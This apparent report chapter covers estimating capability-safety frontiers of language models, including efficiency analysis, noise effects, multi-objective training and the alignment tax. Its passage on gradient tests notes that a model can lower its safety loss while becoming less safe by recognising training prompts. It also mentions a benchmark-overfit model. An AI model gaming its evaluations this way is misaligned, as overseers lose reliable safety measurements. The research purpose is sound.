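High-quantile regression avoids assuming a shape for inefficiency by asking an easier question: what score do only the best few models exceed? Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked it of about 7,000 versions of language models released between 2022 and 2026. They had existing results for about 5,000 and tested the rest themselves. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of pretraining compute, using an S-shaped curve:

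q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where z is the logarithm of compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. The curve cannot fall as compute increases.

Ordinary regression would put this curve through the middle of the data. To push it up to the top, the researchers penalised errors unequally. If r is a model's score minus the curve's value, the penalty is 0.98r when the model is above the curve and 0.02 × |r| when it is below. A model one point above the curve thus counts 49 times as much as one that is a point below, and the best fit leaves about 2% of models above. (They used a slightly smoothed version of this penalty.)

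Zhang and colleagues had two reasons not to use the highest score at each level of compute. The highest score tends to rise with the number of models tested, even if developers have not improved. It also depends entirely on outliers. One small model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but mention overfitting and leaked test questions as possible explanations. In free disposal hull or DEA, this one model would make all similar models look very inefficient.

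The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If the curve still held, 98% of the newer models would be on or below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. A curve that was far too high would also pass this test, because the share cannot exceed 100%. The penalty does detect a curve that is too high, and it also stayed stable on those four benchmarks. Taking compute into account reduced the average error in coverage only modestly, to 2.2 percentage points from 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

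On hard competition mathematics problems, by contrast, the boundary kept rising, so more new models passed the old curve than expected. In a separate analysis by size and date, the estimated top score on these problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, it rose from 15% to 52%. A model of that size that scored 3% in mathematics would once have been on the boundary, even though such models could evidently do far better with methods that nobody had yet applied. A boundary that has been stable for a few years may be nearer the true frontier, but a similar improvement could still raise it.

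Zhang and colleagues say the true boundary could be above their estimate if a rare type of model does consistently better. They designed their curve to show developers what good current practice achieves rather than the maximum.

### When two models set the whole frontier

A single model cannot easily move a boundary based on thousands of models. At the opposite extreme, only two of the 318 models that Du (2026) compared in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* were on the frontier. Du used DEA with price as the only input and a quality score out of 100 as the only output. Both frontier models came from Liquid, which charged $0.01 per million tokens. The average efficiency of all 318 models was 0.087 out of 1.

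This analysis assumed constant returns to scale. With one input and one output, a model's efficiency is then its quality per dollar divided by the best quality per dollar on the market. A model that costs $1 would need to score 100 times as high as Liquid's, which costs one cent, to be equally efficient. That is impossible on a scale that ends at 100 unless Liquid's score is 1 or less. Prices in the data varied 15,000-fold, so they almost entirely determined the efficiency scores. When Du changed the quality scores by 20%, the ranking of the models stayed the same. If Liquid had charged two cents, the measured efficiency of other companies' models could have doubled.

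Prices also include profit. Anthropic's models had an average efficiency of 0.04, and Du attributes the low scores of such companies to premium pricing, not inferior technology. The analysis may help customers looking for cheap text, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could have built a better model with the same resources.

Du also used the Malmquist index, which splits a change in productivity into movement of the frontier and catching up with it. Between the first and last quarters of 2024, the frontier moved by a factor of 4.13 while catch-up was 0.994, so nearly all the progress came from the leaders. For E before and after F, the index gives a frontier movement of 1.05 and a catch-up of 0.95. Their product is 1, as it should be, because E itself did not change.

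### How noise creates false distance

Suppose 100 models all have a true capability of 80, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is realistic for a short test, because a model that gets 80% of 198 questions right has a standard error of 2.8 points. The best measured score rises with the number of models, even though they are all equally capable.

| Number of equally good models | Expected best score | Expected 98th percentile in a large population |
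|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84.6 | 86.2 |
| 100 | 87.5 | 86.2 |
| 1,000 | 89.7 | 86.2 |

With 1,000 models, a typical one would appear to be 12% short of the frontier even though it had already reached it. The 98th percentile doesn't depend on the number of models, but it is still more than six points too high, because quantile regression does not separate noise from skill. Stochastic frontier analysis would do better here because the scores are symmetric around 80, so with enough data the method would find little or no inefficiency.

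Noise in two scores can also make identical models appear to form a trade-off curve with many inefficient models below it. Suppose all 100 models have a true safety of 80 as well, and that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. Rank the models by measured capability. A model is undominated only if its measured safety is higher than that of every model ranked above it. The top model is always undominated, the second is undominated half the time, the third a third of the time, and so on. On average, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 models are undominated, or about five. The other 95 or so look interior. The undominated models must slope downwards on the plot, because if one scored higher than another on both measures, it would dominate it.

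For the same reason, a good fit to a set of frontier models is weak evidence of a law. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measured how well 80 models compressed new text, and fitted a smooth curve to the 20 that no model of the same size or smaller beat. The curve explained 99.2% of the variation among those 20. But selecting models this way guaranteed that performance would improve with size, so some of the fit came from the selection.

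Noise can therefore make a measured distance too large, in which case it is no longer a lower bound. A simple precaution is to use half of the test questions to choose the frontier models and the other half to measure distances from them. Models that scored well on the first half by chance will tend to score lower on the second.

### When an efficient model looks wasteful

A model can also appear to be inside the frontier because the analysis leaves out something it does well. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on decisions about cancer treatment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest score, 0.372. The open-weight model GLM-5 scored 0.322 and would have to score 16% higher to match it, a factor of 1.16. But the whole evaluation cost $20.68 with Claude and $2.07 with GLM-5. When cost is included as an input, GLM-5's factor falls to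 1.00 because no cheaper model matches its score.

GLM-5.1, which scored 0.325 for $3.73, was also on the frontier, but DEA would put it just inside, because sending 9% of the cases to Claude and the rest to GLM-5 would cost the same and score about 0.3265 on average. That difference of half a percent is too small to matter in a noisy test, and it depends entirely on whether a hospital could split its cases this way.

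*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) combines cost and accuracy by dividing the expected cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 10 cents and succeeds half the time, each correct answer costs 20 cents on average. The analysis let a human expert step in wherever that was cheaper. For two-digit addition, the small model Llama-3.1-8B was about 400 times cheaper than OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. For hard competition mathematics, o1 cost $2.85 per problem and the small model cost $15.33, mostly because it often needed the expert. How efficient a model looks can therefore depend on the task and on which costs are counted.

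*CP-Agent* (2026) used DEA to compare programming agents by cost and success rate. The base model without agent software was one of the systems on the frontier. This isn't surprising, because agent software usually adds to the cost, and this version of DEA always puts the cheapest system on the frontier, however badly it performs.

Adding an objective can never increase a model's distance under free disposal hull or DEA, and it often reduces the distance to zero. Anyone whose model looks inefficient may therefore be tempted to add an objective on which it does well. *DeepSight* (2026) scored 14 models on nine kinds of severe risk, and eight of them came top on at least one. Barring ties, at least those eight would be on a frontier for all nine scores, even without capability as an objective. Researchers should choose objectives that users would pay for, and do so before seeing the scores.

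### Measuring capability and safety together

Nobody seems to have fitted a statistical boundary to the safety and capability of a large set of language models. The closest thing is the "Risk Pareto Frontier" of Concordia AI, whose monitoring platform covers models from 15 developers. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* defines it as the set of models for which no other model has both higher capability *and lower safety*. Most of them are reasoning models. This frontier identifies the most worrying models, not the best. In the five-model example, it would contain only C and couldn't be used to estimate how much E could improve. Concordia launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 (AI Safety in China, 2026).

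Other studies come close to estimating this distance. *MoMHa* (2026) plotted accuracy, safety and the number of tokens used, but it compared eleven versions of the software around a model, not different models. *AcademiClaw* (2026) found only weak correlations between the safety and task scores of six agents, and concluded that safety measures did not measurably reduce performance. A weak correlation can't show that, because agents well inside the frontier can hide a trade-off along it. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026) scored 15 models on capability and on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.06 points higher than Kimi-K2.6 on capability and was slightly better at avoiding harm, so it dominated Kimi. Kimi's factor would still be barely above 1, because the two models' safety scores were very close.

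The calculation is easy once the scores are available. Wang and colleagues list two scores for each of 18 models from 2024 and 2025: accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and safety on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes. The table applies the two simplest methods to some of these models, with safety on a scale of 0 to 100. A factor of 1.16 means both scores could rise by 16%.

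| Model | GPQA | Safety | Free disposal hull | DEA | Free disposal hull without o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.4 | 89 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| o3-mini | 77.2 | 77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Nova-Lite | 42.0 | 76 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.03 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 68.3 | 62 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.3 | 60 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.03 |
| Mistral-Large | 44.0 | 24 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.55 |

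OpenAI's o3-mini dominates 14 of the other 17 models, which suggests that most of these developers could have improved both scores at once. But this result depends heavily on a single model. Without o3-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash joins the frontier and GPT-4.1's shortfall drops from 16% to 3%. Because o3-mini reasons before it answers, it may also have used more computing power per question than the other models, and the table doesn't report computing power.

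The safety score is also noisy. It comes from 44 harmful tasks, so its standard error could be as large as 7.5 points, and o3-mini's one-point lead over Nova-Lite is too small to be meaningful. Llama-3.1-8B may be on the frontier because it is incompetent, since an agent that tries to cause harm and fails also scores as safe. The table is best read as a demonstration of the method. Its firmest finding is that Mistral-Large had plenty of room to improve, because that holds whether or not o3-mini is included.

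A serious attempt would need many more models. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two safety tests across seven models, but it disappeared (+0.02) when they tested 18. Estimating a 98th-percentile curve would take even more, because only 2% of models lie above it. That would be about 140 of the 7,000 models that Zhang and colleagues used, but only about four of the 192 in the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues. Those four would have to cover every level of compute and safety.

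Each model would also need capability and safety scores from the same version, with the same settings and surrounding software, along with estimates of compute, cost and speed. Ideally, the models would come from many unrelated families. Testing thousands of models for safety would be expensive, but a sample may be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that a well-chosen sample gave nearly the same capability boundary for about 20% of the cost. With such data, a researcher could estimate the 98th percentile of capability for each combination of compute and safety. If this estimate fell as safety rose, the drop would show how much capability current developers give up for safety, although better methods might still remove the loss.

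Researchers who study neurons have avoided this last problem by comparing real neurons with computer-generated alternatives, including shapes that no animal has. A flaw common to all real neurons therefore could not hide the gap between them and the best possible designs. *Neural Optimization* (Pallasdies, Norton and colleagues, 2021) describes this work on the branching shapes of neurons, which need to send signals quickly without using too much wiring. Layouts that use less wiring than the real ones often exist, but when researchers counted speed as well, the real neurons turned out to be close to the best possible compromises. AI researchers can train some alternative language models for comparison, though not as easily as a computer can generate neuron shapes.

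## Tracing a frontier by training for several objectives

Existing models are scattered unevenly across the plot of capability against safety, so a researcher who wants to see a frontier's shape may have to train more models. Each training run strikes a different balance between capability and safety, and the scores of the resulting models trace a curve. The researcher can keep the base model, data and compute the same, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies' models.

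### Weighted sums and their blind spot

Training needs a single number to improve, so researchers usually combine the objectives into one, a step called *scalarisation*. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

w × capability + (1 − w) × safety

The researcher picks a weight w between 0 and 1, trains a model to make the sum as large as possible, and repeats with other weights. (In practice, training lowers penalties called losses, but the logic is the same.)

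This method can miss good compromises. Suppose the only achievable models are A (60, 90) and C (90, 50) from the earlier example and a new model, D (75, 65). None of them dominates another, so all three are on the frontier.

| Weight on capability | A's total | D's total | C's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 81 | 68 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| 0.6 | 72 | 71 | 74 |
| 0.8 | 66 | 73 | 82 |

D never has the highest weighted score, because A beats it at every weight below 0.625 and C beats it at every weight above 0.5. On a plot, the straight line from A to C passes through (75, 70), and D lies just below that line, in a dent in the frontier. A researcher who tried a thousand weights would find A and C but not D, and might wrongly conclude that nothing better was possible in the wide gap between A and C.

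One alternative is to set a minimum for one score and maximise the other. If safety must be at least 60, C is ruled out and D beats A on capability. Solving this constrained problem directly gives c*(s), the highest capability achievable with safety of at least s.

*Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck* (Tan, Tegmark and Chuang, 2022) compared the two approaches on problems such as grouping the letters of the alphabet to keep as much information as possible in as little space as possible. Almost all of the frontier lay in dents, where only the constrained search could find it. But dents may be less common in neural networks, because a network's weights can change gradually, whereas two letters are either in the same group or not.

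Another alternative, *Chebyshev scalarisation*, starts from an ideal point that combines the best capability with the best safety, here (90, 90), and looks for the model whose largest weighted shortfall from that point is smallest. With equal weights, the method selects D, whose largest shortfall is 25, compared with 30 for A and 40 for C. According to *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a survey of these methods by Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), it can reach every point on a frontier if the researcher tries all the weights. It can also return a model that still has room to improve on one score, as A does once F exists.

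The largest shortfall is awkward to train on because it can switch suddenly from one objective to the other. A smoothed version replaces it with

μ × ln(Σ exp(αᵢdᵢ/μ))

where dᵢ is the shortfall on objective i, αᵢ is its weight and μ controls the smoothing. With both weights set to 1 and μ = 5, D's result is 25.6 instead of 25.

### Do neural networks have dents?

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) studied simple networks in which several tasks share one hidden layer and every output is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, one network can be the best at all of them, so there is no trade-off. If the layer is narrower, improving performance on one task can worsen it on another.

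The researchers trained networks with a single hidden unit to predict the forces in three joints of a robot arm, using 100,000 random weightings. Most of the networks were good at only one or two of the tasks. The weighted sums missed much of the middle of the frontier, where performance was more balanced, but multiple-gradient descent, a method explained below, found solutions there.

This is weaker evidence about capability and safety than it may seem. For networks with a single hidden unit, Hu, Xian and colleagues proved that weighted sums reach the whole frontier if every negative correlation between the tasks' best predictions can be removed by reversing the signs of some of those predictions. That is always possible with two tasks, so in this setting weighted sums can miss part of the frontier only when there are at least three. They also acknowledge that carefully tuned weighted sums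 have often done as well as more elaborate methods in experiments on larger networks.

They suggest filling dents in the frontier by choosing between two networks at random. Tossing a coin between A and C gives average scores of (75, 70), which beat D's. But average scores can be a poor guide to safety, as with the mixtures in data envelopment analysis.

### Covering many preferences with fewer runs

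A curve with twenty points normally takes twenty training runs. An alternative is to train a single *conditional network* that takes the desired balance between objectives as an input. The balance changes at random during training, and the network learns to respond to each one. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) explains that this approach relies on the best solutions often forming a simple, continuous shape. Some versions use a second network, called a hypernetwork, to generate the weights of the first. Either way, one system has to handle every balance, so its curve may fall short of the one that separate runs would produce.

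A cheaper method mixes the weights of finished models. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start with one pretrained model and fine-tune a separate copy for each objective. If the copies have weights θ₁ and θ₂, the mixed model has weights

(1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

Moving λ from 0 to 1 produces a series of models without further training. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model, to summarise news. One copy earned rewards for complete summaries and the other for factual ones. The mixtures scored above the straight line between the two copies and traced almost the same curve as models trained separately on weighted sums of the rewards.

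Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces a model that performs badly, but it works for fine-tuned copies of the same model because their weights stay close together. The method therefore explores only models near that starting model. Agreement with the weighted-sum curve is only weak evidence that the estimated frontier is correct, because both methods could miss the same better models.

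### Weight averaging and the alignment tax

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) also used weight averaging in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, which *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the first comprehensive study of the alignment tax. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to give answers that a reward model judged helpful and harmless. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation got steadily worse, while common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined.

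The researchers tried several methods to reduce these losses, including stopping training early, penalising large changes to the weights and training fewer parameters. Each preserved some capability but lost some reward. Averaging the weights from before and after the training gave a better trade-off than nearly all of them.

Lin and colleagues then divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged each block in a different proportion. This produced a curve beyond the one they had traced using the same proportion for every block. Averaging only the earliest layers raised both the reward and the capability scores. They suggest that both kinds of task depend on the same basic features of language, which these layers represent.

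The method also improved Zephyr-7B-β, a model that other developers had released. Its win rate against GPT-4 rose from 8.1% to 9.3% and its reading score from 37.5 to 38.9. Its common-sense and translation scores also rose slightly. The gains are small, but they suggest that the original was an interior model on these measures. None of the four scores measures safety on its own, though, and the training reward mixed harmlessness with helpfulness. Lin and colleagues write that they did not eliminate the tax, and they do not settle how far it could be reduced.

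*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (Hu, Minixhofer and Collier, 2025) later extended the result to newer models and showed that post-training can also worsen calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, post-training lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma-3-12B from 42.4% to 39.8% and raised its calibration error from 0.02 to 0.53. Averaging the weights from before and after post-training raised accuracy more than four percentage points above the post-trained model's and recovered much of the lost calibration.

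The pattern was similar for Llama-3.1-8B on the science test GPQA:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 31.5% | not given |
| After post-training | 29.1% | 0.320 |
| Mixture, 70% post-trained | 33.0% | 0.065 |

GPQA has only a few hundred questions, so the differences in accuracy may be due to chance, but the improvement in calibration is much too large for that. The mixture dominates the post-trained model on these two measures, though it may not when safety is included, because the researchers found that toxicity increased as they moved towards the original model. The 2025 survey also reports that methods for reducing the tax have left a small loss of capability.

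### A test for room to improve

Plotting a curve takes many models, but a test based on *gradients* can be used to check whether small changes to a single model would improve it. An objective's gradient lists how fast the objective rises as each of the model's parameters increases, so it points in the direction of fastest improvement.

Take a model with only two parameters. Suppose the gradient for capability is (1, 0) and the gradient for safety is (−0.6, 0.8). Raising the first parameter helps capability and harms safety, so the gradients conflict. To find out whether some other change would help both, the researcher looks for the shortest weighted average of the two gradients:

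d = λ × (1, 0) + (1 − λ) × (−0.6, 0.8)

Sener and Koltun (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization*, give a formula for the best λ, which here is 0.5. The shortest average is therefore

d = (0.2, 0.4)

A small step along d changes each objective in proportion to the dot product of d and that objective's gradient, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. This is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.2 for capability and 0.2 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.2 for safety, so a step of 0.01 times d raises both by about 0.002.

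The weighted averages of two gradients form a line segment, and d is the point on it nearest to zero. If d lies between the ends, the line from zero to d meets the segment at a right angle, so both gradients extend equally far in the direction of d. If d is one of the ends, the other gradient extends at least as far in that direction as d does. So whenever d is not zero, a small enough step along it improves every objective.

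Suppose the gradients are (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average with equal weights is zero. Any small change that raises capability lowers safety at the same rate, and changing the second parameter has no immediate effect on either. The model is *Pareto stationary*, meaning that, to a first approximation, no small step improves both objectives.

Conflicting gradients are weak evidence of a trade-off between two objectives. Researchers say two gradients conflict if the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, but a small change to the model's parameters can still improve both objectives as long as neither gradient is zero and they don't point in exactly opposite directions.

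### Two ways of using the gradients

*Multiple-gradient descent* turns the test into a training method. It computes d, takes a small step along it, and repeats until d is zero. PCGrad, which Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced, removes the conflicting part of each gradient before adding them up. If gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

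g₁ − (g₁·g₂ / |g₂|²) × g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way, using the original g₁. Here g₁·g₂ means multiplying the matching entries and adding them up, as before.

In the example above, both methods move in the same direction as the plain sum of the gradients. They differ if one gradient is much longer than the other. Suppose the safety gradient is five times as long, (−3, 4), while the capability gradient is still (1, 0).

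| Method | Direction of step | Effect on capability | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 4) | −2 | +22 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | (0.5, 0.5) | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 4.48) | +0.64 | +16 |

The effects are per unit of step size, for very small steps. The plain sum reduces capability because the longer safety gradient dominates, even though another step would improve both. PCGrad still favours safety but no longer harms capability.

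If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, PCGrad removes both and stops. Yu and colleagues proved that with two convex losses, which have no separate valleys where training can get stuck, PCGrad either stops at such a point or reaches the lowest possible sum of the losses. They reported large gains in robot control, but later studies found that well-tuned weighted sums could often match such methods.

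Neither method lets the researcher choose where on the frontier to end up. A model that starts with high safety and low capability may need to lose some safety to reach a more balanced trade-off, but multiple-gradient descent only takes steps that improve both. *Exact Pareto Optimal Search for Multi-Task Learning and Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2021) makes this point and presents a method that lets the researcher specify a preferred trade-off. To trace the whole frontier, a researcher needs either such a method or many starting points.

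### Why passing the test proves little

If d is not zero, the model is in the interior, as measured by its training losses. If d is zero, the model may still be far from the frontier, because the test covers only small changes to the weights. Model B could pass it even though F dominates B, since F's weights may be far from B's. Sener and Koltun note that every Pareto optimal model is stationary but that a stationary model need not be optimal. A stationary model is sure to be optimal if all the losses are convex and every objective has a positive weight in the average that gives zero, but the losses of neural networks are not convex.

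The result also applies only to the parameters the researcher included. Suppose the model with gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gains a third parameter that helps both objectives, so that the gradients become (1, 0, 0.5) and (−1, 0, 0.5). Their shortest average is now (0, 0, 0.5), and a step along it improves both objectives. The conflict arose because the model was too small, as it did in the networks whose shared layer was too narrow.

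Data and losses matter in the same way. A safety loss might measure how closely a model imitates a set of written refusals. If those refusals reject harmless chemistry questions, the safety and capability gradients could cancel out, and better examples might remove the conflict. The safety loss can also fall while the model becomes less safe, for instance if it learns to recognise the training prompts.

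In practice, researchers estimate gradients from small batches of examples because exact gradients are often unavailable or require too much computation, as *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* (2022) points out. Random errors in these estimates will almost never cancel exactly, so even a stationary model can appear to have room to improve. A sensible check is to compute d on one set of examples, take the step, and see whether both objectives improve on another set.

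### Comparing traced curves

Researchers who trace curves with two methods need a way to decide which curve is better. *Hypervolume* is the area that a set of models dominates, measured from a chosen reference point. (With three or more objectives it is a volume.) With the reference point at (0, 0), A, B and C dominate an area of

60 × 90 + 20 × 80 + 10 × 50 = 7,500

Adding F raises the hypervolume to 7,900. This measure is practical for language models because it does not require a known frontier, but its value depends on the reference point.

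| Reference point | Area for A and C together | Area for B alone |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 6,900 | 6,400 |
| (50, 40) | 800 | 1,200 |

Moving the reference point reverses the ranking. *Variable Search Stepsize for Randomized Local Search in Multi-Objective Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) sets the point a tenth of the range beyond the worst scores among randomly sampled solutions. A fixed rule like this at least prevents researchers from choosing the point that favours their own method.

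Rame and colleagues instead measured the area between the curve and an ideal point, where lower is better. On one summarising task, mixing weights scored 0.367 and separate training runs scored 0.340. On another, mixing was slightly better, with 1.176 against 1.186. Mixing weights takes less compute and therefore sacrificed little performance on these tasks.

*Generational distance* is the average distance from each traced point to the nearest point on the true frontier. *Inverted generational distance* is the average distance from each frontier point to the nearest traced point, so it also increases when the traced curve misses part of the frontier. Both can be computed only when the true frontier is known, as it is for artificial test problems but not for language models.

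When the frontier is unknown, researchers often substitute the best points that any of the compared methods found, as *HEMO* (2026) does. They then measure only the distance from best practice. If A, B and C are the only models, their generational distance is 0. Adding F puts A 25 points from the nearest frontier model and B 11.2 points away, while C stays at 0, so the average rises to 12.1.

Two methods can have the same hypervolume even when one is much farther from the frontier. Holly, Silber and colleagues (2026), in *The Offline-Frontier Shift*, compared methods on test problems with known frontiers. On one problem, the best generative method, which learns to produce designs resembling its training data, had the same hypervolume (10.64) as the best evolutionary method. But its designs were farther from the frontier, scoring 0.40 against 0.25 on a version of generational distance. Without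 a known frontier, a researcher could not have measured this difference and would have seen only the equal hypervolumes.

### What a traced curve proves

When a point on a traced curve comes from a model that was trained and tested, that point is achievable, apart from errors in the model's scores. A curve can therefore show, as F did, that a trade-off between existing models was only apparent.

Training models for several objectives can trace a frontier, but it cannot rule out better models beyond that frontier. A confidence band around the curve accounts for noise in the scores, but not for models that nobody trained. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the true frontier is unknown in real applications and that better data, starting models or training algorithms could improve on the one they trace. They therefore define the frontier relative to a particular fine-tuning procedure, which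 makes their claim precise but much narrower than a claim about capability and safety in general.

Lin and colleagues' experiments show that a curve can beat nearly every rival method and still fall short of the limit. Their averages with equal proportions produced such a curve, which could reasonably have been mistaken for the limit. They then improved on it by choosing three proportions instead of one, without training the model any further.

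### When is a search hard enough?

No number of failed training runs can prove that a curve is impossible to pass, but some searches are much more informative than others. Suppose 30 independent runs, chosen at random from a stated range of settings, all fail to pass the curve. If 10% of such runs could pass it, the chance of 30 failures would be only about 4% (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04). The researcher can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about 10% of similar runs would succeed, although this conclusion does not extend to other kinds of runs.

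Researchers can use extra compute to do more training runs, which searches the same achievable set more thoroughly, or to train a larger model or extend each run, which may enlarge the set. Both are useful, but researchers should report them separately.

The choice of base model matters because fine-tuning and weight mixing usually stay close to it. A stronger search would use several unrelated base models and, where affordable, vary the pretraining too. It would also vary which parts of the model are trained. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* that training only selected attention heads, the components that relate words to one another, gave a better trade-off than training all of them.

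Researchers can change the training data to test whether a conflict comes from the examples or from the objectives themselves. They could replace blanket refusals with answers that help as much as is safe, or add more capability examples to the safety training. These changes are fair unless the claim is about a fixed dataset.

It also helps to test the search on a problem whose answer is known. Holly and colleagues repeatedly removed the best designs from their data and checked how close each method could still get to the frontier. As they removed more, the average distance from the frontier rose from 0.33 to 0.46 for the generative methods and from 0.11 to 0.17 for the evolutionary methods. An AI researcher could set aside the best existing model, F, and try to match its scores within the same limits without using its weights or training recipe. If the search finds only A, B and C, its failure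 to beat F is not much evidence that F is on the true frontier.

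## How fairness and robustness research tested whether trade-offs were real

Failing to find a better model does not prove that none exists. Researchers met this problem earlier with classifiers, simpler systems that sort inputs into categories. They disputed whether a classifier has to lose accuracy to treat groups of people fairly, and whether it has to lose accuracy to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. In both disputes, researchers were sometimes able to draw conclusions about models that nobody had trained.

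### A cost of fairness that follows from arithmetic

Suppose a company trains a classifier to identify good job applicants, using managers' past ratings as the correct answers, or *labels*. One standard of fairness, *demographic parity*, requires the classifier to accept the same share of each group. Another, *equal opportunity*, requires it to accept the same share of the good applicants in each group. A perfectly accurate classifier always meets equal opportunity, because it accepts every good applicant. But it violates demographic parity whenever good applicants make up a larger share of one group than of the other.

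It is easy to calculate how much demographic parity limits accuracy. Suppose the labels mark 50 of 100 people as good in one group and 30 of 100 in another. A classifier that accepts 40 from each group must disagree with at least 10 labels in each, so its accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Accepting any other equal number gives the same limit or a lower one. The limit follows from the two rates alone, so it holds for every classifier, regardless of its size or how much data it learns from.

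But the proof concerns accuracy measured against the labels, which may be wrong. Suppose the second group also had 50 good workers, but the managers overlooked 20 of them. A classifier that accepts exactly the 50 good workers in each group is perfectly accurate and fair, yet it agrees with only 90% of the labels. The company would wrongly conclude that fairness lowered accuracy by 10 points.

*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) showed this with simulated data in which the researchers knew the truth. They compared the problem to that of a university that cares about applicants' potential but can observe only their grades. A fairer model did worse than an unfair one when judged by the biased labels, but when judged by the truth it did about equally well and discriminated much less. With real records, nobody knows how many good workers the managers overlooked, so a company can't tell how much of the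 measured drop in performance is real.

*Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) lists four assumptions behind claims that fairness must reduce a business's profit or hinder its other goals. They are that measurements are accurate, that the sample is unbiased, that the measure of success has a certain mathematical shape (strict convexity), and that today's decisions do not affect later results. The last assumption fails if, for example, hiring more people from one group leads to better applicants from that group later.

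### Confidence limits for an achievable curve

Most real tasks have no such simple proof, because even the best classifier makes mistakes. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) therefore estimated the limit statistically in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*. They defined τ*(ψ) as the lowest unfairness achievable with accuracy of at least ψ by any model in a stated class, such as neural networks of a given design. This is the same kind of quantity as c*(s), the highest capability achievable at a given level of safety.

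Researchers trained one conditional network for about 105 minutes, then traced a whole trade-off curve by setting different balances between accuracy and fairness. Most of the other methods they tested needed 40 runs of around 100 minutes each.

The curve alone can mislead because test data vary by chance. When Taufiq and colleagues tested one model on two different samples, one of the resulting curves looked clearly worse than the other. They therefore set aside a tenth of each dataset to calculate confidence limits. If L is a lower limit on a model's true accuracy and U an upper limit on its unfairness, each with 97.5% confidence, then

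τ*(L) ≤ U with at least 95% confidence

Suppose a model is right on 85% of 5,000 held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes little beyond independent examples, L is 1.9 points lower, or 83.1%. If the model's acceptance rates for two groups differ by 6 points, and U is 10, the researcher can be 95% confident that this model, and therefore at least one model in the class, achieves at least 83.1% accuracy with a gap of at most 10 points. If the model is badly trained, the limit will be loose but still valid.

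The opposite limit, on how fair any model could be, is much harder to establish, because one unfair model doesn't rule out fairer ones. Taufiq and colleagues had to subtract a further term, Δ, which is their model's distance from the frontier, or the amount by which its unfairness exceeds the minimum possible at its accuracy. Nobody can observe Δ, so they estimated it by training two more networks separately and taking the largest amount by which either beat the conditional network. They also proved that Δ shrinks towards zero as training data increase, provided that training finds the fairest model in the class on those data at the required accuracy, which real training may not do.

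The two limits divide the plot into three regions. A *suboptimal* result is more unfair than the upper limit, so a fairer model with the same accuracy very probably exists. A *permissible* result lies between the limits, and an *unlikely* one is fairer than the lower limit. Taufiq and colleagues sorted the results of seven other methods into these regions, using four datasets that covered incomes, criminal records, celebrity photos and online comments.

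| Method | Unlikely | Permissible | Suboptimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training against a rival network that guesses the group | 3% | 51% | 45% |
| Correcting a finished model | 0% | 65% | 35% |
| Log-sigmoid fairness penalty | 0% | 66% | 33% |
| Reduction to a series of ordinary training problems | 0% | 79% | 21% |
| Linear fairness penalty | 1% | 85% | 14% |
| Smoothed estimate of unfairness | 0% | 97% | 3% |
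| Separate networks trained on weighted sums | 0% | 98% | 2% |

Nearly half of the results from the method in the top row were more unfair than they needed to be, so someone who had tried only that method would have greatly overestimated the conflict between fairness and accuracy. There were almost no unlikely results, which supports the lower limit, but only modestly, because all the methods trained on the same data and may share a weakness that a new method could fix.

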